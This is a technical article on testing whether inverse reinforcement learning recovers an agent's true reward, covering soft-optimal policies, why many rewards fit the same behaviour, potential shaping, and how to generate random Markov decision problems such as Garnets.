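# Testing whether inverse reinforcement learning recovers the true reward, using randomly generated decision problems

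## What inverse reinforcement learning is and what the test checks

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of what the agent does. The reward function represents what the agent is trying to achieve by scoring each thing it might do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

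Rewards are often hard to write by hand. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, uses driving as an example. A programmer would have to list everything a good driver cares about and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. An IRL method would instead estimate those weights from recordings of people driving.

Many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so a method can return a reward that fits the recordings perfectly but isn't the driver's. One way to check a method is to try it on an artificial agent whose reward the tester already knows, in a small, randomly generated decision problem, and see whether it recovers that reward.

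### Markov decision processes and soft-optimal policies

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

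A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that makes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

as large as possible. The discount factor sets how much the future counts. At $\gamma = 0.95$ a reward ten steps away is worth about 60% of the same reward now; at $\gamma = 0.25$ it is worth about a millionth.

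The value function $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the same total for an agent that takes action $a$ first:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

An agent that simply maximises reward takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that such an agent typically uses one action per state, and that its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. An observer can therefore tell which action has the highest $Q$, but not how much higher it is than the others.

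Much of the literature therefore gives the agent a bonus for randomness. The bonus is a number $\lambda$, the temperature, times the entropy of the agent's choice, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The value function then includes the bonus as well as the reward. The policy that maximises the two together is the soft-optimal policy, and it has a simple form:

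$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{b}\exp(Q(s,b)/\lambda)}, \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{b} \exp(Q(s,b)/\lambda).$$

The agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(value / temperature), so every action has some chance of being chosen. If two actions have values 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 52% of the time at temperature 10. At temperature 0.1, it almost never takes the worse one.

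An observer can invert the formula to find the difference between two action values, which equals $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two action probabilities. This reveals much more than a pure maximiser's policy would, but it is information about $Q$, which combines the immediate reward with the value of the next state. The observer also can't determine the overall level of the reward, because adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises every action value by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and leaves the policy unchanged. At best, therefore, a method can recover the reward from a policy up to an additive constant.

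There are two standard explanations for why a real agent would behave like this. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the bonus as a way to model an imperfect agent's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Economists derive the same formula differently, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their models, the agent always takes its best action, but it also responds to temporary influences that the observer cannot see. If those influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the agent's choices look soft-optimal to the observer. Rawat and Rust prefer this explanation because it is not clear why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. The mathematics of the test is the same under either explanation.

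### Imitating an agent and learning what it wants

Some people use IRL to build a machine that behaves like the demonstrator, the agent whose behaviour the method observes (many papers call it the expert). Others use it to learn what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, and only they need the right reward.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that their algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, and they acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover that reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from the kerb, with unknown weights. If the learner's policy produces the same expected discounted total of every feature as the expert's policy, the two earn the same expected discounted reward whatever the weights are. The learner can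 therefore match the expert's totals even if its estimated weights are wrong.

A reward that reproduces the observed behaviour works as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose a commuter turns left at the same junction every morning, towards a street with a café. She may like the café or she may like turning left, and either reward reproduces her behaviour. If the café moves to the street on the right, the two rewards predict opposite turns.

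The turning-left mistake is always possible, because a reward can be constructed from observed behaviour alone by multiplying the logarithm of each observed action probability by the temperature. Rawat and Rust show that this reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but generally differs from the true one and can give wrong predictions once the transition probabilities change.

Economists have long worried about such changes. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy, because people adjust their decisions to the new conditions. Cao and colleagues cite his critique as the reason for seeking the specific reward an agent faces, not just any reward that fits its behaviour. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so economists cannot tell directly from past data what a lower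 tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and used the estimates to simulate other tax rates. The simulations favoured a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol.

An engineer who wants to retrain a driving policy for icy roads is in the same position as the Danish tax authorities. So is anyone who hopes to use IRL to teach human values to AI systems, because those systems will face situations that nobody demonstrated. Owain Evans and a co-author associate the proposal to teach values this way mainly with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

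### From Kalman's question to Ng and Russell

The problem is older than machine learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law, which is a rule for steering a machine according to its current state, and asked for all the performance indices that would make it optimal. A performance index plays the role of a reward function, and Kalman's question already allowed for more than one. He answered it fully for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable.

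Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Thomas Sargent, for example, studied what employers' hiring over time reveals about their costs. In machine learning, the problem dates from Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Russell's version is to work out which reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and of what it senses, and a model of its physical environment. Cao and colleagues credit Russell with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function.

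Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published the first three algorithms, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two assume that the observer knows the entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Ng and Russell called the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. The set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. To choose among the rest, they suggested the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. This is a sensible way to choose, but the chosen reward is not guaranteed to be the agent's own.

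Most later methods assumed a soft-optimal demonstrator instead of a perfect maximiser, following work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues from 2008 onwards. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called this the most popular formulation of IRL.

### The test in five steps

The test has the same outline whichever method is on trial.

1. Generate an MDP. The tester draws the transition probabilities at random, and usually the reward as well.
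2. Compute the demonstrator's policy, normally the soft-optimal one for that reward.
3. Hide the reward. The method still receives the states and actions, and usually the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature. It also receives either the policy itself or trajectories sampled from it.
4. Run the method.
5. Compare the recovered reward with the true one, allowing for a constant.

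The last step has to compare the recovered reward with the true reward. Comparing only the policies in the original environment tests imitation, and the turning-left reward would pass that test.

The test uses artificial problems because the tester sets the true reward and can compare the recovered reward with it. Nobody knows a human's true reward. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps. Its developers could measure the improvement in the recommended routes, which was between 16% and 24%, but they could not check the parameters against what travellers really want.

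Small problems also let the tester compute the demonstrator's policy almost exactly. The tester guesses the value function, computes the action values from that guess, puts them into the formula for $V$ above to get a better guess, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.95$ about 270 passes cut it a millionfold. A pass takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. That is about 500 operations for the ten states and five actions in Cao and colleagues' numerical example.

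Larger problems quickly become impractical to solve exactly. Dividing six continuous variables into ten steps each gives a million states, and each pass takes about five trillion operations. A tester would then have to approximate the policy, so the demonstrator might not be soft-optimal for its own reward. If the method returned the wrong reward, it would be hard to tell whether the method or the demonstrator caused the error.

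### Whether the data determine the reward, whether the algorithm finds it, and whether there are enough data

Even with an exact demonstrator, a bad score can mean several things.

The data may not determine the reward. Whether they do depends on the decision problem and the kind of observation, so no algorithm can remove the ambiguity. In slides presented at a machine-learning conference, Villin (2024) lists this as a separate challenge that is present even when the demonstration is infinitely long.

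The algorithm may also fail to find the reward even when the data determine it. Most methods search step by step for a reward that fits, and the search can stop too early or settle on the wrong one.

An algorithm can also recover the true reward when the data do not single it out. Ng and Russell's method includes a penalty that favours rewards which are zero in most states, and The Gradient reproduces one of their test problems, in which only one state carries any reward. Success on such a problem may owe as much to the penalty as to the demonstrations. A randomly drawn reward with no special pattern is less likely to give a method this advantage.

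Finally, the method may have too little data. If the tester supplies trajectories instead of the policy, the method must estimate each action probability, for instance from how often the demonstrator took the action in that state. These frequencies converge on the true probabilities as the trajectory grows, provided that the demonstrator keeps returning to every state. But rewards depend on the logarithms of the probabilities, and for rare actions a small error in the probability can greatly change the logarithm. If the demonstrator takes an action 2% of the time, there is a 13% chance that it never appears in 100 independent visits to the state. The estimated probability is then zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity.

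The tester can separate these explanations by controlling what the method receives. Supplying the exact policy, as Cao and colleagues do, rules out a shortage of data. If the recovered reward then fails to reproduce the policy, the search has failed. If it reproduces the policy almost perfectly but still differs from the true reward by more than a constant, the search has succeeded and the observations do not determine the reward, so more demonstrations of the same policy in the same environment would not help.

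## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more about its reward than one that always takes the best action. But many rewards still fit its exact policy, because one number per state can be chosen freely.

A decision problem with two states, A and B, is enough to show both cases. The agent can choose "stay", which keeps it where it is, or "move", which always takes it to the other state. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in B and 0 for each step it begins in A, whichever action it takes. The discount factor is 0.5.

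### A demonstrator that always takes the best action

A perfect maximiser in this problem goes to B and stays there. That behaviour fits the true reward, but it also fits a reward of 0 in A and 100 in B, or 5 in A and 6 in B. It fits any reward that is the same everywhere too, such as Ng and Russell's zero reward.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a state-only reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states express the same preferences. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial. They also do not require an algorithm to recognise a constant reward, because an indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one that has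 preferences. An algorithm that always detected indifference would therefore sometimes misjudge an agent that has preferences.

They take a second kind more seriously and call it experimental unidentifiability: two rewards differ in more than their units, and the observed environment does not separate them. Its extent follows from a condition that Ng and Russell derived in 2000. Write $P_\pi$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, $P_a$ for the matrix under action $a$, and $R$ for the list of state rewards. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

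$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 .$$

The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state for an agent that follows the policy. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to a better next state. In the two-state problem it reduces to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. The observer learns only this inequality, because every pair of rewards that satisfies it fits the behaviour.

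Even more rewards fit the same behaviour if the reward can differ between actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole set for a maximiser that uses every optimal action. A reward in the set can be constructed by first choosing any value for each state. Each optimal action then gets the reward that, added to the discounted value of the next state, equals the value of the current state. Every other action gets less than this rule would give it, by any amount. The behaviour therefore shows that heading for A is worse than heading for B, but not whether it is very slightly worse or catastrophic.

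One reward in this set assigns 1 to the observed action in each state and 0 to every other action. The positive values must be equal or nearly equal, although Cao and colleagues write as if any positive values would do. Suppose an agent stays put in both states, A and B, and the proposed reward assigns 1 to staying in A and 1,000 to staying in B. An agent maximising that reward would leave A at once.

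Recordings of a maximiser can reveal even less about the reward than its policy does, because the maximiser may never visit some states. For example, a maximiser that starts in B never goes to A. Skalse and colleagues' analysis implies that the recordings then fit any rewards in A that do not make leaving B worthwhile.

### Every reward that fits a soft-optimal policy

Now suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal with temperature 1. It has the same two destinations in either state, and the reward is 1 higher in B than in A, so $V(B) = V(A)+1$. After discounting, heading for B is worth 0.5 more than heading for A. The demonstrator therefore heads for B with probability $e^{0.5}/(1+e^{0.5}) = 0.622$ from either state, and for A with probability 0.378. Solving for the values gives $V(A) = 1.948$ and $V(B) = 2.948$.

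An observer can infer the gap of 0.5 from the policy, but not how much of it comes from the immediate reward and how much from the value of the next state.

Cao and colleagues' first theorem describes everything that remains possible. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Then exactly one reward makes $\pi$ the soft-optimal policy and $v$ the value function:

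$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) \;-\; \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \;+\; v(s).$$

The first term comes from the observed behaviour. It is never positive, and it is lower for actions that the agent takes less often. The second term subtracts the future value that the action brings, because the agent already counts that value when it chooses. An action that leads to high-value states therefore needs less immediate reward to explain how often the agent takes it. The third term shifts the rewards of all actions in a state by the same amount, so that the state's total value is $v(s)$.

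To check the theorem, put $f$ into the formula for the value function. The term $v(s)$ comes out of the logarithm and $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$ becomes a factor $\pi(a|s)$, which leaves

$$V(s) = v(s) + \lambda\log\sum_a \pi(a|s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\lambda}\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,[V(s')-v(s')]\Big).$$

$V=v$ is a solution, because each exponential is then 1, the probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm is 0.

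$V=v$ is also the only solution. Suppose $V$ exceeds $v$ in some state, and let $d$ be the largest excess. The last term averages discounted excesses, so it cannot be larger than $\gamma d$. In the state with the largest excess, this gives $d \le \gamma d$, which is impossible because $d$ is positive and $\gamma$ is below 1. The same argument shows that $V$ cannot fall below $v$. With $V=v$, the action value is $Q(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)$, and the soft-optimal formula returns the policy $\pi$.

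No other reward fits. Any reward $r$ that makes $\pi$ soft-optimal has some value function $V$, and the soft-optimal formula gives $\lambda\log\pi(a|s) = Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ and solving for $r$ gives the theorem's formula with $v=V$. The choices of $v$ therefore correspond one-to-one with the rewards that fit.

Cao and colleagues also reach the same answer with a quick count. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ degrees of freedom, one for each state. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 unknowns and 40 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom. Giving the agent more actions does not reduce this, because each extra action adds $n$ unknowns and $n$ independent numbers.

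One of the $n$ free numbers only shifts all rewards by the same constant, since adding $c$ to every $v(s)$ adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to every reward. No method can recover this constant from a policy. The other $n-1$ free numbers change the differences between rewards.

### Four rewards for one policy

In the two-state problem the count is four unknowns, two observations and two free numbers. Each row here is a reward that makes the agent head for B with probability 0.622:

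| Reward | $v(A)$, $v(B)$ | Stay in A | Move from A to B | Move from B to A | Stay in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.948, 2.948 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability reward | 0, 0 | −0.974 | −0.474 | −0.974 | −0.474 |
| Journey reward | 1.948, 0.948 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reversed reward | 4, 0 | 1.026 | 3.526 | −2.974 | −0.474 |

The log-probability reward corresponds to the turning-left reward in the commuter example. It gives −0.474 for heading to B and −0.974 for heading to A, wherever the agent starts. The journey reward does not favour being in any particular state, but it rewards travelling to B and penalises travelling back.

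The reversed reward is higher in A than in B for either action. The agent still tends to leave A, because leaving gives 2.5 more immediate reward than staying, while being in B afterwards reduces discounted future value by only 2. Leaving is therefore better by 0.5, as before. Anyone who took this reward to describe what the demonstrator wants would conclude that the demonstrator prefers A.

Some methods select one of these rewards by assumption. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This amounts to making $v$ constant and assuming the demonstrator ignores the future. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, makes a similar point about adversarial IRL, a 2017 method that trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from the learner's.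 If training succeeds completely in a deterministic environment, the classifier's score for each transition equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. Splitting that score into a reward and a correction for future value requires further assumptions.

Unlike the other ambiguities, ambiguity about the reward's scale depends on how the agent chooses its actions. A maximiser acts the same whether the reward at B is 1 or 10, but the soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 heads for B more often when the reward is larger, and would do so 99.3% of the time if it were 10. How often it goes elsewhere depends on how much reward it loses by doing so, which lets us infer the scale from its behaviour. An agent that acted at random one time in ten and otherwise took the best action would also make mistakes, but their frequency would not depend on the size of the reward.

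Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged, so a reward of 10 at temperature 10 again gives a probability of 0.622. An observer who doesn't know the temperature can therefore recover the reward at best up to a positive factor and an added constant.

### Potential shaping

A closely related freedom to the choice of $v$ appears in work on making an agent learn faster by rewarding it for progress. Such bonuses can backfire. If an agent earns a bonus for each step towards its goal and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect bonuses forever by going back and forth.

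Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that is always safe. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. For each transition from $s$ to $s'$, add

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward. This is potential shaping. Over a whole trajectory the discounted bonuses cancel one another, since the potential that the agent gains on entering a state is the potential that it gives up on leaving. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every route from the same start therefore gains or loses the same total, and the optimal policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of bonus schemes to bonuses that do not have this form.

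Two rewards that fit the same soft-optimal policy differ in exactly this way, with the potential equal to the difference between their value functions. For example, a potential of 0 in A and 2 in B turns the true reward in the two-state problem into the journey reward. It adds $0.5 \times 2 - 0 = 1$ to the reward for moving from A to B. It adds $0.5 \times 2 - 2 = -1$ to the reward for staying in B, which cancels the true reward of 1.

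Kang restates the result in this form: two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. (Kang writes the potential with the opposite sign, which makes no difference because the potential is arbitrary.)

In the 1999 paper, Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that potential shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes to a reward that are safe for a maximiser when nothing more is known about the environment. Any other change may make the resulting policy suboptimal. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, their proof needs an assumption about the transition probabilities, and Jenner and colleagues weakened it in 2022. In one known environment, many more changes are safe for a maximiser, such as lowering the reward of an action that it never takes. Any such change would alter how often a soft-optimal agent takes the action.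 For a soft-optimal agent, potential shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in the reward, even in a single environment.

The two results also differ when the environment changes. The bonus of Ng and colleagues depends on the state the agent reaches, so adding it leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any transition probabilities. The reward in Cao and colleagues' theorem depends only on the state and the action, and it averages over next states using the original environment's transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the average no longer matches them, and two rewards that used to produce the same policy may produce different ones.

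*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result from small tables of states and actions to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In these tasks, the potential may differ from one step to the next and must be zero after the last one. Otherwise, rewards that fit the same behaviour can differ only on combinations of state and action that occur with probability zero.

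They also show how the ambiguity affects training when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Their training objective has no curvature in exactly those directions where changing the weights amounts to potential shaping. Minimising the objective doesn't favour one reward over another along such a direction, so where the algorithm stops depends on its starting point or on some added preference, for example for small weights.

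### The same result in economics

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, where unseen influences take the place of the entropy bonus. John Rust showed in 1994 that behaviour does not generally determine the utilities in these models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out exactly how much information is missing in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*.

They use a model with two periods and note that the argument extends to any finite number. If an analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen influences, and the utility of one reference action in every state, now and in the future, then exactly one set of utilities for the remaining actions fits the observed choices. If the analyst fixes different values, another set of utilities fits the same choices equally well. The utility of the reference action is one number per state, which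 matches the $n$ free numbers in Cao and colleagues' count.

Kang proves that Gumbel influences with mean zero and unit scale give the same action values and policy as an entropy bonus at temperature 1, so the result also holds for soft-optimal agents.

Magnac and Thesmar also attribute the difficulty to looking ahead. If someone chooses only once, and the distribution of the unseen influences is known, an observer can infer the difference in utility between any two options from how often each is chosen. When choices have later consequences, the observer can infer only differences in value between whole plans. In each comparison, one plan takes some action now and the reference action next, while the other takes the reference action both times. Both continue optimally after that. The observer cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the first step and how much from later ones.

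If the discount factor is also unknown, the observer cannot tell whether the agent looks ahead, a point Magnac and Thesmar credit to Charles Manski. In the two-state problem, an agent with a discount factor of 0 that earns 0.5 for heading to B and nothing for heading to A also heads for B with probability 0.622. If the tester supplies the true discount factor and temperature, only the $n$ numbers remain in doubt.

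Economists usually deal with the remaining numbers by assigning the reference action a reward, often zero, in every state. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, for example, the model specifies the payoff from replacement in advance. Kang calls this a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is enough for fitting behaviour, but in a test of recovery the tester must supply the reference action's true reward. If an analyst of the two-state problem sets the reward for staying to zero in both states, the calculation returns the journey reward, which fits the behaviour perfectly but is wrong because the true reward for staying in B is 1.

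### Which uses can tolerate the ambiguity

Maximising any of the four rewards in the table means heading for B, so any of them can be used to find a good policy for the same environment. But they can't be used to tell whether the observed agent likes being in B.

Skalse and colleagues turn this observation into a general test. A source of data is good enough for an intended use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in that use. An exact soft-optimal policy is good enough for computing an optimal policy in the original environment, because potential shaping never changes which policy is optimal. A maximiser's policy is also good enough for this, though it narrows down the reward much less.

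A badly wrong reward can pass that test. Recovering the true reward up to a constant is a much stricter aim, under which the $n-1$ remaining numbers count as errors.

If the demonstrator is soft-optimal and data is unlimited, recording trajectories instead of the policy makes the reward just slightly more ambiguous. Skalse and colleagues show that the only added ambiguity is in the rewards of transitions the demonstrator can never reach.

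Other kinds of data can remove the ambiguity. Suppose an observer asks the agent to compare short pieces of experience, and the agent's answers are noisy in the same way as a soft-optimal agent's choices. Skalse and colleagues show that comparing a single transition with no transition reveals that transition's reward exactly. In the two-state problem, at temperature 1, the agent would prefer one step of staying in B to no step 73% of the time. The log of those odds is the reward, 1, because the comparison doesn't involve future value. If the agent compares only complete trajectories from the possible starting states, much of the ambiguity remains, because shaping changes the total reward of every trajectory from the same start by the same amount.

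The amount of ambiguity also depends on which kinds of reward the observer considers possible. Skalse and colleagues mostly allow the reward to depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. This adds ambiguity because behaviour depends only on each action's average reward over the possible next states. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, it could give a reward of 1 in both cases, or 2 in one and 0 in the other, and the agent would act the same. This extra ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

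Restricting the reward further, so that it depends only on the state, rules out many potentials because shaping with them would make the reward depend on the action too. In the two-state problem, only the true reward and rewards that differ from it by a constant remain. In larger problems, the transition probabilities determine whether other rewards also remain.

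## Generating the random environment, the reward and the demonstrator

The tester chooses how to draw the transition probabilities, what reward to use and what rule the demonstrator follows. These choices affect how much the demonstrator's behaviour reveals about its reward. Some make the test impossible to pass, and others make it so easy that a method can do well without separating immediate reward from future value.

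The usual argument for random problems is that nobody picked them to suit a method. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) uses them as a less biased basis for comparison than a few specific problems. But the tester still picks the distribution the problems come from.

### Dense transition probabilities

For each state and action, the tester needs a row of $n$ probabilities, one for each possible next state, that add up to 1. The most obvious choice is to draw the row uniformly from all such lists. Chafaï (2007), in *The Dirichlet Markov Ensemble*, proves that this amounts to drawing each row independently from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal 1. To do this, the tester draws $n$ numbers from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and divides each by their total. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) includes random MDPs of this kind among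 its test problems.

These rows are dense, meaning every next state has a positive probability. The demonstrator can therefore get from any state to any other in one step, and a long enough recording visits every state.

The drawback is that the demonstrator's actions matter less and less as the problem grows. Each row spreads its probability over all the states, so every action leads to roughly the same mixture of good and bad ones. Chafaï gives the variances and covariances needed to work out the size of the effect. In a uniformly drawn row, each probability has variance $(n-1)/(n^2(n+1))$, and any two have covariance $-1/(n^2(n+1))$. If the states have fixed values $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the expected next value $\sum_j p_j v_j$ therefore has variance

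$$\frac{n\sum_j v_j^2-\big(\sum_j v_j\big)^2}{n^2(n+1)}=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{n+1},$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the values across states, or their spread. The expected next value thus varies between actions with a standard deviation of $\sigma_v/\sqrt{n+1}$. That is 0.30 of the spread with 10 states, 0.24 with 16 and 0.10 with 100. (The calculation treats the values as fixed, although they depend slightly on every row.)

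If the reward is state-only, the observer can infer it only from this weak influence. For example, with 100 states, rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9, the values have a spread of about 0.29, and two actions in the same state typically differ in action value by about 0.04. A soft-optimal demonstrator with two actions and a temperature of 1 then takes the better action about 51% of the time.

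If the reward depends on both state and action, dense rows cause the opposite problem. With five actions per state and the other settings unchanged, future value varies between actions only about 4% as much as the immediate reward does. The log-probability reward ignores the future, so it gets the differences between actions in the same state almost right. It gets the differences between states wrong, but a score based only on comparisons within each state would not show this.

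An action's effects also fade quickly. Chafaï conjectured from simulations that the second-largest eigenvalue of a large random matrix of this kind has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of states. The starting state's influence shrinks by roughly this factor at each step, so with 100 states it would fall to about 10% after one step and 1% after two.

### Garnets

Garnets avoid this by limiting where each action can lead. Archibald, McKinnon and Thomas introduced them in 1995. The name stands for "Generic Average Reward Non-stationary Environment Testbed", according to Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, although most versions now in use are stationary and discount future rewards. Besides the number of states and actions, the tester sets a branching factor $b$, the number of possible next states for each action.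 Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, describe the procedure exactly. For each state and action, the tester takes these steps:

1. Draw $b$ different next states at random, each equally likely.
2. Draw $b-1$ numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, and sort them.
3. Use these numbers to cut the interval from 0 to 1 into $b$ pieces.
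4. Give each chosen state the length of one piece as its probability, and give every other state zero.

Suppose $b=3$, the chosen states are 2, 5 and 9, and the cuts fall at 0.30 and 0.45. The action then leads to state 2 with probability 0.30, to state 5 with probability 0.15 and to state 9 with probability 0.55.

Cutting the interval in this way draws uniformly from all lists of $b$ probabilities. A Garnet with $b=n$ is therefore the dense problem again, and one with $b=1$ is deterministic. In between, the expected next value has variance

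$$\sigma_v^2\,\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\frac{2}{b+1}-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

For large $n$ this depends almost entirely on $b$. The table gives the resulting standard deviation as a fraction of the spread of values.

| States | Dense rows | Garnet, $b=4$ | Garnet, $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

With 100 states and $b=2$ possible next states per action, two actions in the same state have no next state in common 96% of the time, so the choice between them affects where the agent goes next.

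*Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016) describes Garnets as totally abstract but still representative of problems that arise in practice. They are plainly abstract, but it is harder to accept that they are representative. In most practical problems nearby states lead to one another, whereas an action in a Garnet may lead to any state.

A small branching factor can also leave some states unreachable. Kozuno and colleagues use 8 states, 2 actions and $b=2$. About 8% of such problems contain a state that no action leads to, compared with less than 1% at Geist and colleagues' setting of 30 states, 4 actions and $b=2$. This does no harm if the method receives the exact policy, but if it receives trajectories, the demonstrator can visit the state only by starting there. The tester should then vary the starting state or discard the problem. A Garnet can also move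 through its states in a fixed cycle. *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) rules this out by giving every action a 0.001 probability of leaving the state unchanged.

The name "Garnet" does not specify how the tester drew the rows. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* gives each of the $b$ next states the same probability. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* draws the branching factor itself, anywhere from 1 to $n$, for every state and action. With 100 states, half of its actions can lead to more than 50 states, so the problem is close to dense. It also sets the probabilities by drawing numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and dividing by their total, which makes them more equal than a uniform draw of the whole row would. In a fully dense problem with 100 states, this would cut the demonstrator's influence from 0.10 of the spread to about 0.06.

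*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) describes Garnets as typically sparse, but generates them by drawing a normally distributed number for every next state, exponentiating it and normalising the results. Every next state therefore has a nonzero probability, and the spread of the normal draws determines whether a few states get most of the probability.

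Lowering the parameter of the Dirichlet distribution also concentrates the probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues, 2018) uses a parameter of 0.01 with 100 states. Every next state remains possible, but a few have nearly all the probability. With parameter $\alpha$, the variance of the expected next value is $\sigma_v^2/(n\alpha+1)$, so the standard deviation in these problems is $0.71\sigma_v$, about the same as in a Garnet with three next states. Unlike a Garnet's branching factor, $\alpha$ has to shrink as the number of states grows to keep the standard deviation at this level. With 10,000 states, a parameter of 0.01 would give only $0.10\sigma_v$.

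For most tests of reward recovery, a Garnet with a small branching factor is a better default than a transition matrix with dense rows, though dense rows are acceptable with about ten states.

### Rewards for states or for actions

A single soft-optimal policy never determines a state-action reward up to a constant, but it can determine a state-only reward that precisely if the transition matrices satisfy a rank condition. A test with one demonstrator should therefore draw a state-only reward, unless its purpose is to show that different rewards can produce the same policy. State-action rewards suit tests with several demonstrators or environments.

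Random MDPs commonly set rewards either for each state or for each state-action pair. Kozuno and colleagues draw a reward between −1 and 1 for each state. *From Optimization to Control* (2023) draws a cost between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair, in Garnets with 50 states, 5 actions and 10 possible next states per pair.

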